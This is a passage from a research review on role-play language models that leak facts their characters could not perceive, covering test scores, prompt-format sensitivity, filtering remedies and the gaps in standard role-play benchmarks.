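Similar gaps appear outside role-play. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the SimpleToM stories in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. The model correctly identified what people didn't know in 99.4% of cases, but it predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, or 63.2% when the model was reminded what those people knew. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a probe could identify the relevant privacy norm perfectly from the activity inside four small models, yet the models still disclosed private details in 24% to 39% of 270 scenarios.

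How the prompt states a limit also matters. If it only lists the character's languages, the model has to infer that the character doesn't understand Spanish. Marking the speech itself as not understood lowered net use by 21.6 points, and a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 32.7. Even with that sentence, net use stayed between 39 and 69 points for six of the 11 models.

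Wording can also change whether models leak more of the speech a character can't hear or the speech a character can't understand. When notes marked both limits, models leaked unheard speech 27.1 points more than foreign speech. But unheard speech leaked less when the scene description said it was inaudible and the only information about the foreign speech was a list of languages. A tester who wants to know which limit is harder therefore needs to state both in the same way.

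Leakage increased with model size in the Qwen3.5 family, where net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. The smallest models may have leaked less because they understood less of the speech, so a low score from a small model is not good evidence that it can keep to what the character knows.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

A second set of scenes, which includes Mira's, uses shorter prompts with a single event. The table gives average net use for the 11 models on 96 scenes with invented characters, whom the models could not know from training.

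| What is hidden | What the character can still observe | Net use |
|---|---|---|
| Speech it cannot hear | Nothing | 74.7 |
| Speech in a language it does not know | Someone says something in that language | 35.6 |
| An action it cannot see | Someone appears to put something away | 60.6 |
| A message it cannot read | Someone sends a message | 72.0 |

An average over the four rows would hide large differences within a model. Gemma-4-12B had a net use of 79 points for private messages but 24 for hidden actions. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech that its character couldn't understand, but it repeated unheard speech and private messages in most replies. A developer whose game hides information only in secret letters would therefore learn little from a test of foreign languages.

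Four of the models also chose which of two places their characters would search, and the hidden fact pointed to one of the places. When Zhang switched the fact from the second place to the first, the share of characters who searched the first rose by 49 to 63 percentage points, depending on how the fact was hidden. In a stealth game, a guard played by such a model could walk straight to a hiding place that the player had whispered to a friend. A judge that read only the dialogue could miss this failure, because the guard might never say anything wrong.

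The same four models kept using hidden facts later in a conversation. After four neutral exchanges, net use was still between 51 and 71 points, and for foreign speech it had risen from 42.6 to 58.2. The event stayed in the prompt throughout, so the test did not measure memory, but it shows that a model that keeps a fact hidden in its first reply may reveal it in a later one.

### Models that kept the boundary

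Zhang also ran six proprietary models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, on the game scenes. The companion always asked what had been said, so these results should be compared with the 82 and 87 points above, not the 67 and 72. The first four columns of results give net use in points, and the last gives permitted use in per cent.

| Model | Foreign speech, languages listed | Foreign speech, marked as not understood | Foreign speech, stated in a sentence | Unheard speech, marked as inaudible | Permitted use |
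|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 78.3 | 93.8 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely used speech hidden from the character. They still reported nearly everything the character was allowed to know, so caution alone doesn't explain this. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used hidden speech more often, although it recognised the limit on the character's knowledge in 96.5% of scenes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised the limit every time but leaked about as much as the smaller open-weight models.

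These models ran at their lowest available reasoning setting. When Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 high reasoning effort, its net use with the list of languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, and its permitted use was 100% when the character spoke the language.

That result does not hold for most of the open-weight models. Across seven of them, turning on reasoning barely changed average net use for foreign speech and lowered it by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18 points. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, as its net use rose from 63 to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character did not understand, but its reply still gave the location of the wallet they had mentioned.

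### Writing as an author

Zhang suggests that models leak because they were trained on so much fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice, so training gives models practice at continuing scenes from an all-seeing position. To test this, Zhang had the open-weight models write the character's line as the author of the scene instead of playing the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, only six points below role-play. The result fits this explanation, but similar scores could have different causes, and the study did not examine the models' internal activity.

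The study's title, *The Curse of Knowledge*, refers to people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when judging what someone else will think. This effect may be small in humans. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated a well-known experiment about a girl whose sister moves her violin while she is out of the room. Adults who knew the violin's new location thought the girl slightly more likely to look there. Across seven experiments, the effect was less than half the original estimate. Slightly changing a probability estimate is also a much milder error than having a character repeat a conversation it never heard, so the shared name is weak evidence that the two errors have the same cause.

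### The same scene in a different format

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B seemed to handle unheard speech well in the short prompts, where their net use was 4 and 9 points, but in the longer game prompts it was 51 and 60. To find out why, Zhang took the short prompts and replaced one part at a time with the version from the game prompts. The table shows net use for unheard speech when the companion asks about its content, with all values but one rounded to whole points.

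| Model | Short prompt | New system prompt | New character sheet | New scene layout | New question | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | Not tested | 0 | 0 | Not tested | 21 |

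The part that mattered most differed by model. Changing only the layout of the scene record took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points (61 in an appendix chart), while Qwen3.8-27B was most sensitive to the character sheet. Both effects appeared again on 96 new scenes, where the layout alone took Gemma from 0 to 96 points and the character sheet took Qwen from 6 to 72. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero when either of these parts changed alone but reached 21 when all four parts changed together. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below one point even with all four changes.

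Each swap replaced a whole component, so the experiment doesn't show which detail of the layout affected Gemma. But a low score in one format didn't guarantee a low score in another, so a developer who reorganises the prompt after testing needs to run the test again, even if the new prompt contains the same secret and marks it as inaudible.

Research on other tasks has also found that prompt format has large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports 30-point shifts from changing only the separator between worked examples.

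Such a shift is sometimes just a scoring problem, but that can't explain Zhang's results. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions to four models with five sets of formatting instructions. Phi-4 scored 0.7% when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, mainly because the scoring program could find a valid answer in only 2.8% of its replies. Zhang's characters replied in ordinary speech, and the open-weight models' average permitted use stayed between 80% and 100% in every format. The format changes affected how well models withheld hidden speech, but the models kept reporting audible speech.

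### Rules, lists and filtered prompts

The simplest remedy is to add a rule to the prompt. When Zhang told the open-weight models that a character knows only what it could perceive and understand, net use fell by about 20 points from starting values of 82 and 87, but permitted use also fell by nine points. Telling models to preserve the character's knowledge boundaries roughly halved the leak of foreign speech in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, to about 23 points each, but made no real difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which stayed near 84.

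A second remedy is to have the model "list only what X can perceive and understand right now" and then reply from that list. This lowered average net use in the game scenes by 64.7% and reduced permitted use by only two points. It worked well when the list left out the hidden facts, as it did for Gemma-4-31B and three other models. But GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. Developers who use this method therefore have to know the hidden facts and check the lists for them.

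The idea comes from earlier work on stories about false beliefs. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had models list the events a person knew about, then answer a question from those events alone. On one set of questions, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67.3% to 81.0%. Doing both steps in a single prompt worked much less well. Lists written by people worked best, which suggests that success depends on the quality of the list.

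The most reliable remedy is to filter the scene before the model receives it. Zhang's version, the character view, uses the software's record of who could perceive what. It keeps every event the character could perceive and replaces the others with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The table compares methods on six open-weight models. Each cell gives net use in points, then permitted use in per cent.

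| Method | Unheard speech | Foreign speech | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 57.2 / 89.7 | 31.0 / 91.5 | 45.7 / 79.3 | 56.8 / 94.2 |
| Full scene with a written rule | 34.4 / 93.4 | 32.3 / 95.6 | 27.2 / 96.6 | 31.3 / 96.8 |
| Model filters the scene itself | 47.7 / 93.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | 22.2 / 81.5 | 4.8 / 53.0 |
| Software removes the hidden event | 0.1 / 89.1 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | −0.1 / 90.9 |
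| Character view | 0.1 / 89.0 | −0.1 / 87.8 | −0.1 / 80.5 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

Net use falls to zero, as expected, when the secret is removed from the prompt. More importantly, permitted use stayed high, and in a larger test with all 11 models it did not fall. When models did the filtering themselves, they often removed too much. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, and its permitted use fell from 86% to zero.

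The character view has an advantage over removing the event entirely that the table doesn't show. Characters mentioned the part of the event they could observe in 100% of replies under the character view, but in only 32% when the event was removed. A player who saw Alex hide something in front of Mira would find it odd if she had noticed nothing.

Other systems filter in a similar way. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of Werewolf, a party game with secret roles. Only the game engine stores the full list of roles, and each player's prompt contains only what that role may see, which they call "a code-level boundary rather than a prompt-level instruction". One system in the review by Mian and colleagues lets designers choose which parts of a scene the model receives. Tang and colleagues added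 visibility tags to facts from novels for the same purpose.

Filtering can make characters less successful at their tasks, because they lose information they should not have had. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral to simulate conversations between characters with private goals. The characters achieved their goals more often when they could see each other's goals and secrets. A lower success rate after adding a filter therefore does not necessarily mean that the filter is faulty.

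Filtering also can't remove what the model learned in training, such as who taught Beth Harmon to play chess.

### How far to trust the scores

The scoring program searches replies for 12 objects and 12 places, along with their synonyms. To check it, one annotator labelled 150 replies and another labelled 640, without seeing the models, the conditions or the program's scores. Excluding eight replies that the second annotator could not settle, the human labels matched the program's scores on whether the reply used the hidden fact in 773 of 782 cases. In every condition, net use calculated from the human labels was within 2.8 points of the program's figure. The disagreements in the smaller sample involved borderline phrases, such as "the lot" for a parking lot.

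This strongly supports the scoring, though a study author labelled the larger sample, and each reply had only one human label, so the check can't show how often people would disagree. The definition of a leak is fairly generous, since naming either the object or the place is enough. If a reply must name both, net use in the game scenes falls from 66.7 to 47.8 points for foreign speech and from 72.2 to 54.5 for unheard speech.

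A program that looks for names will miss a secret that influences a reply without appearing in it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and had them write a story. The word never appeared, but when it was "violin", one story described a slender stringed instrument. Given a word and two stories, another model matched the word to the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told more strongly to hide the word, most models steered so far away from it that their avoidance was detectable. Short jokes did not reveal the word, partly because the models kept telling the same few, so the short replies in Zhang's scenes may have little room for such hints, while a character who narrates a long scene would have more.

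The scenes are short, come from templates and each contain a single hidden fact. In a real game, a character may have overheard half of one conversation and been told about another, and the prompt may cover hours of play. Zhang did not test scenes like that, which could make the boundary harder to keep or the secret easier to overlook. The character view also depends on correct records. If the software wrongly marks Alex's remark as audible, the filter will pass it on, and Mira will repeat it.

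## What standard role-play scores miss

Most published scores for role-play models come from general benchmarks, which measure things like voice, factual accuracy and the quality of conversation. A high score may not show that a model also keeps to what its character knows. Some general scores rank models in much the same order as a boundary test, but others hardly change when a model handles boundary questions differently.

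### Four common benchmarks

| Benchmark | Characters | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| RoleBench | 100, mostly English-speaking | Word overlap with a reference reply |
| CharacterEval | 77, from Chinese novels and scripts | A trained model rates 12 qualities from 1 to 5 |
| WikiRoleEval | 100, in English and Chinese | An LLM judge identifies the speaker from four candidates, rates knowledge, and checks whether the model rejects questions it should not answer |
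| MT-Bench, role-play part | 10 roles | GPT-4 rates replies over two turns, out of 10 |

WikiRoleEval, the test set that came with Ditto, is the only one of the four with a separate score for rejecting questions beyond the character's knowledge. None has a separate score for correcting false premises. CharacterEval has a "knowledge hallucination" rating, but ERABAL describes that rating as mainly about knowledge of the world, not of the character.

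RoleBench's word-overlap scoring is also poorly suited to boundary queries, because a reply can share most of its words with the reference answer and still reveal a fact the character shouldn't know.

### The same models on both kinds of test

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two smaller models, Baichuan2-13B and Mistral 7B, on general benchmarks and on ERABAL's boundary dialogues, in which the user's messages are meant to hide a false claim about the character. They also trained the smaller models on three kinds of data: RoleBench's dialogues, questions meant for another character (as in Ditto), and ERABAL's dialogues. The last two columns use the same four-way identification method.

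| Model | MT-Bench role-play | WikiRoleEval | ERABAL boundary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 7.60 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Baichuan2, RoleBench training | 7.80 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Baichuan2, Ditto-style training | 7.80 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Baichuan2, ERABAL training | 8.05 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.20 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, RoleBench training | 8.30 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
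| Mistral, Ditto-style training | 8.35 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, ERABAL training | 8.50 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Every model scored much lower on the boundary set than on WikiRoleEval. After a correction for lucky guesses, the judge's recognition rate for Baichuan2's characters was 60% on WikiRoleEval and 25% on the boundary set. For GPT-4, the rates were 73% and 39%.

Yet the two tests rank the nine models almost identically, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. WikiRoleEval's identification score is therefore a good predictor of how these models rank on the boundary set, but not of how well each one does. The rankings may also be similar because both tests use the same method, which gives higher scores for a recognisable voice.

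MT-Bench is less useful even for ranking. Mistral without ERABAL training scores higher on it (8.20) than ERABAL-trained Baichuan2 (8.05), although Baichuan2 did much better on the boundary set. GPT-4 has the highest MT-Bench score in the table but did worse on the boundary set than both ERABAL-trained models. Tang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is less sensitive to their training because most of its roles are functional rather than human-like characters.

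A general score can improve without any gain at the boundary. Training Baichuan2 on RoleBench raised its MT-Bench score by 0.20 but changed its boundary score by −0.02, which could easily be chance in a set of 500 dialogues. The MT-Bench gain is also weak evidence, since it amounts to four extra points across 20 ratings (ten roles with two turns each). More surprisingly, the training raised the share of unsuitable questions that Baichuan2 rejected on WikiRoleEval from 72% to 79%. Learning to reject questions about another era evidently did not help with remarks closer to the character's own life.

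Ditto-style training raised Baichuan2's boundary score by 0.04 and Mistral's by 0.07, less than half of what each gained from ERABAL training. (The paper prints Baichuan2's gain from Ditto-style training as 0.02, but its own scores give 0.04.)

### Limits of the comparison

WikiRoleEval and the boundary set use different characters, so some of the drop in scores between them may come from characters who are harder to identify, or from wrong candidates who are more similar to the right one. A cleaner test would give the same characters both ordinary messages and boundary queries, with the same four candidates each time.

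GPT-4's scores may also come from different versions of the model. The WikiRoleEval score of 0.80 is from the June 2023 version, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.70. Tang and colleagues do not say which version they used for the boundary score.

Another weakness of the training gains is that one pipeline produced both the training dialogues and the boundary test. A model trained on this material could improve just by learning the usual form of ERABAL's queries, or by imitating how GPT-4, which was also the judge, writes a character. Tang and colleagues kept the training and test characters separate, so the models could not simply memorise facts about the test characters.

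Tang and colleagues trained the Ditto-style models on questions about the same characters. These models gained less than ERABAL, which suggests that exposure to the characters was not enough to produce ERABAL's results. But they did not train on messages resembling the test, so we can't tell how much of ERABAL's advantage came from a better grasp of the character and how much from familiarity with the format.

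The table's ERABAL rows also combine scores from different versions of each model. Tang and colleagues trained the versions for the boundary test on dialogues with 100 characters. They trained the versions for the general benchmarks on dialogues with all 190, including the boundary test set, and then trained them to prefer faithful replies over unfaithful ones. Baichuan2's scores of 8.05 on MT-Bench and 0.62 on the boundary set therefore come from different versions of the model.

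### Gains and losses on CharacterEval

CharacterEval's 12 ratings show in more detail what ERABAL training changed. The table lists six of them, before and after the full training.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Baichuan2 | Change | Mistral | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hallucination (higher is better) | 2.80 → 2.78 | −0.02 | 2.53 → 2.51 | −0.02 |
| Behaviour in character | 2.72 → 2.99 | +0.27 | 2.75 → 3.00 | +0.25 |
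| Consistency during the conversation | 3.75 → 4.01 | +0.26 | 3.11 → 3.64 | +0.53 |
| Human-likeness | 3.64 → 3.95 | +0.32 | 2.95 → 3.51 | +0.56 |
| Communication skills | 2.66 → 2.25 | −0.41 | 2.64 → 2.28 | −0.37 |
| Empathy | 2.97 → 2.76 | −0.21 | 2.83 → 2.46 | −0.37 |

The rating for knowledge hallucination barely changed in either model, though judging by its name, boundary training should have affected it first. Either the training did little to stop characters from inventing things, or CharacterEval's conversations rarely give them a chance to.

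In *CharacterBench*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary conversation reveals few of a character's features at a time. A reply to "You must have sacrificed a lot" may show how a 17th-century character feels about sacrifice, but it is unlikely to show whether the character knows about computers, so a tester has to ask about them.

Tang and colleagues call the losses in communication skills and empathy slight. Both are modest on a five-point scale, but the loss in communication skills is the largest change in any of Baichuan2's 12 ratings. The researchers think that training a model to play characters weakens its general conversational ability. Their role-play prompt may have contributed, since it limits replies to 50 words and tells the model not to be too polite.

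CharacterEval's overall ranking may not be a good guide to what users prefer, either. For *CharacterBench*, ten people each talked with ten models in Chinese for at least 20 turns per conversation and then scored them. The ranking from their scores correlated at only 0.21 with CharacterEval's, but at 0.73 with CharacterBench's. The comparison covers only ten models, and CharacterBench's developers ran it.

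### High personality ratings beside leaks

TimeChara scores the same replies in both ways. With instructions alone, GPT-4o failed more than half of the questions about the character's future, but its replies averaged 6.26 out of 7 for personality. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on those questions but averaged 5.89 for personality. No combination of model and method in the main test averaged below 5.6 for personality.

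More worryingly, the hints that Ahn and colleagues added about timing and attendance lowered the personality ratings of all four models. With the hints, GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes about the future, but its personality rating fell to 6.02. The ratings of the other three models fell by between 0.13 and 0.17. A developer who compared the two versions of any of these models by personality alone would have chosen the one that leaked more knowledge the character shouldn't have.

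The judge seems to rate characters higher when they disclose information freely, which may explain part of the fall. Ahn and colleagues also suggest that a character who does not know what the user means has less chance to show personality, which would make the lower ratings partly fair. A tester could check whether the hints also changed the character's voice by comparing personality ratings with and without hints on only the questions the character can answer. If those ratings were the same, the loss would come from the denials rather than a general change in voice.

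### Hiding the character's name

General benchmarks mostly use famous characters, so a model can draw on what it learned about them in training as well as on the profile. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, measured how much the name itself contributes. They replaced the name of the character being played with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then restored the name in the replies before scoring.

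On CharacterEval, the average for character consistency changed as follows:

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. It came mainly from lower scores for behaviour and manner of speaking, while the knowledge score changed little. In a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of replies and more often chose those written with the name. Peng and Chen conclude that names carry important information for role-play models. That seems right for GPT-4o, but the CharacterEval results for the other two models don't support so strong a claim.

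The effect could be larger than measured, because the prompts still contained many clues to the character's identity. A profile without Harry Potter's name may still mention Ron and Hermione. In one example, a model playing an unnamed Draco Malfoy complained about Longbottom and his Remembrall, although the question mentioned neither. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may identify a character from other people's names, nicknames and well-known traits.

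They also found that GPT-4o's character score rose from 2.80 to 2.98 when its prompt included a four-letter personality type. The type came from GPT-4o's own in-character answers to a questionnaire and contained no facts about the character's life. A general character score can therefore improve without the model learning anything that would help it correct a false claim.

Peng and Chen did not test boundary queries, where removing the character's name could help or hurt. A model that doesn't realise it is playing first-year Harry may be less likely to mention his future wife. But it may also be unable to correct a user who puts him in Slytherin, unless the profile gives his house. Testers who hide names should therefore limit false premises to facts in the profile. Such a test would be more informative for a newly invented character, because the profile is all the model has.

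### A character's values against conventional morality

A model can answer correctly about everything its character knows and still make a choice the character would not. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23,871 dilemmas based on nearly 8,000 short character descriptions. GPT-4o expanded each description, wrote a scenario, and identified the moral values that applied. It then wrote an opposing value for the character. The tested model had to choose between two actions and explain its choice in character.

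The 17 models chose the action that matched the character's value in 12.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 58.5% (GPT-4.1) of cases, and only five did so more than half the time. Making the dilemmas harder changed little.

Lai and colleagues regard the moral choices as a failure of role-play, arguing that the model sets aside the values of the role specified in the prompt. On this view, a model that gives a greedy merchant a convincing voice but has him make generous decisions portrays him only superficially.

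*CharacterBench* does nearly the opposite. Its morality robustness score rewards a model for keeping to positive morality even when the profile describes an immoral character. The same choice could therefore count as a failure in one benchmark and a success in the other.

The two positions are easier to reconcile in practice than this suggests. CharacterBench's moral tests include insults, crimes and physical harm, while many of RoleCDE's dilemmas are everyday conflicts, such as whether a trade compliance officer should report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. A model could play an officer who doesn't report the problem and still refuse to insult the user.

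In some of RoleCDE's dilemmas, the moral choice may not be out of character. In one, a community leader connects people in her neighbourhood and reports local problems. Her assigned value is to put "individual autonomy and personal gain over communal considerations". Qwen2.5-7B chose to protect community harmony, which fits her description better than her assigned value does. After training on RoleCDE, it chose personal gain. Lai and colleagues count this as an improvement, but another reader of the profile could call it a character error. People had checked how strongly the values in each dilemma conflicted, but a conflict can be strong because the assigned value does not suit the character.

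RoleCDE tests values rather than knowledge, so it doesn't measure whether a model would reveal a secret, but it does show another change that a standard benchmark did not detect. RoleCDE training moved decisions towards the character's values in all eight categories of role. On RoleBench's role-specific questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B's word-overlap score was 0.238 before training and either 0.234 or 0.238 afterwards, depending on the training method. Lai and colleagues take the stable scores as evidence that the training did not harm general role-play. However, a developer who looked only at RoleBench would not have noticed that the characters were making different choices.

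### Boundary items in newer benchmarks

Some newer general benchmarks do include boundary items. CharacterBench has 1,472 of them, about 6% of its samples, under the heading "boundary consistency". People wrote the questions from the character's profile. One example, a question to a 17th-century character about computers, is of the easier kind, in which a single word is out of place.

The overall average can hide the result. CharacterBench reports 13 scores, so a difference of a full point in boundary consistency moves the average by less than 0.08. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, published scores for a range of models, including these:

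| Model | Boundary consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.40 | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.10 | 3.61 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4o | 3.98 | 3.26 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.76 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan-NPC | 4.13 | 2.98 | 3.30 | 3.69 |
| Peach 2.0, 9B | 3.43 | 3.49 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| CoSER Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.96 | 3.05 | 2.97 | 3.67 |

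Baichuan-NPC and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same average score, but Baichuan-NPC scored 0.44 points higher on boundary consistency. Among the nine large models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on human-likeness and engagement and lowest on boundary consistency. The same was true of Peach 2.0 among the nine smaller models made for role-play.

This resembles the TimeChara result, in which more talkative characters got higher personality ratings. Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, since it did well on both human-likeness and boundary consistency. The scores are also approximate. In English, scores from CharacterBench's judge model correlated with human scores at 0.65 for boundary consistency and 0.53 for both human-likeness and engagement.

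RAIDEN's two boundary scores show differences that an average would hide. In *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents*, a model without role-play training averaged 0.57, but it scored 0.69 for knowledge of the character's script, 0.61 for contradictions of it and 0.48 for the limits of the character's knowledge. *RAIDEN-R1* (2025), which trains models to improve their knowledge of the script and memory of the conversation, uses both boundary scores only as supplementary measures.

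Other general benchmarks still have no separate boundary score. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CoSER, CharacterBench and CharacterEval as widely used. CoSER's four scores cover storyline consistency, storyline quality, human-like behaviour and fidelity to the character. *MemRole* (2026), which uses CoSER-style scoring, includes knowledge under character fidelity, along with personality, speaking style, relationships and behaviour. A convincing speaking style could therefore offset a leaked secret in the fidelity score. *MemRole* lists wrongly revealed or withheld information as a separate type of error in its training feedback, but not in the four scores.

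*DREAM* (2026) also uses CoSER's four scores and adds a fifth for whether characters reveal knowledge from later in the story. Characters could still pass despite other boundary failures, such as accepting a false claim about the past or repeating a remark they could not have heard.
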